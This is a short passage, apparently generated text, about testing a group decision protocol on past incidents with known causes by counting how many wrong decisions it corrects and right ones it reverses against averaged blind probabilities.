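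None of these studies tested the steps together. The company can do this by running the protocol on past incidents whose causes it knows. It can then count how many wrong decisions the protocol corrects and how many right ones it reverses, compared with using the average of the blind probabilities. The discussion in this example takes about 15 responses, five times as many as the blind round alone, so to justify them it should correct clearly more decisions than it reverses.
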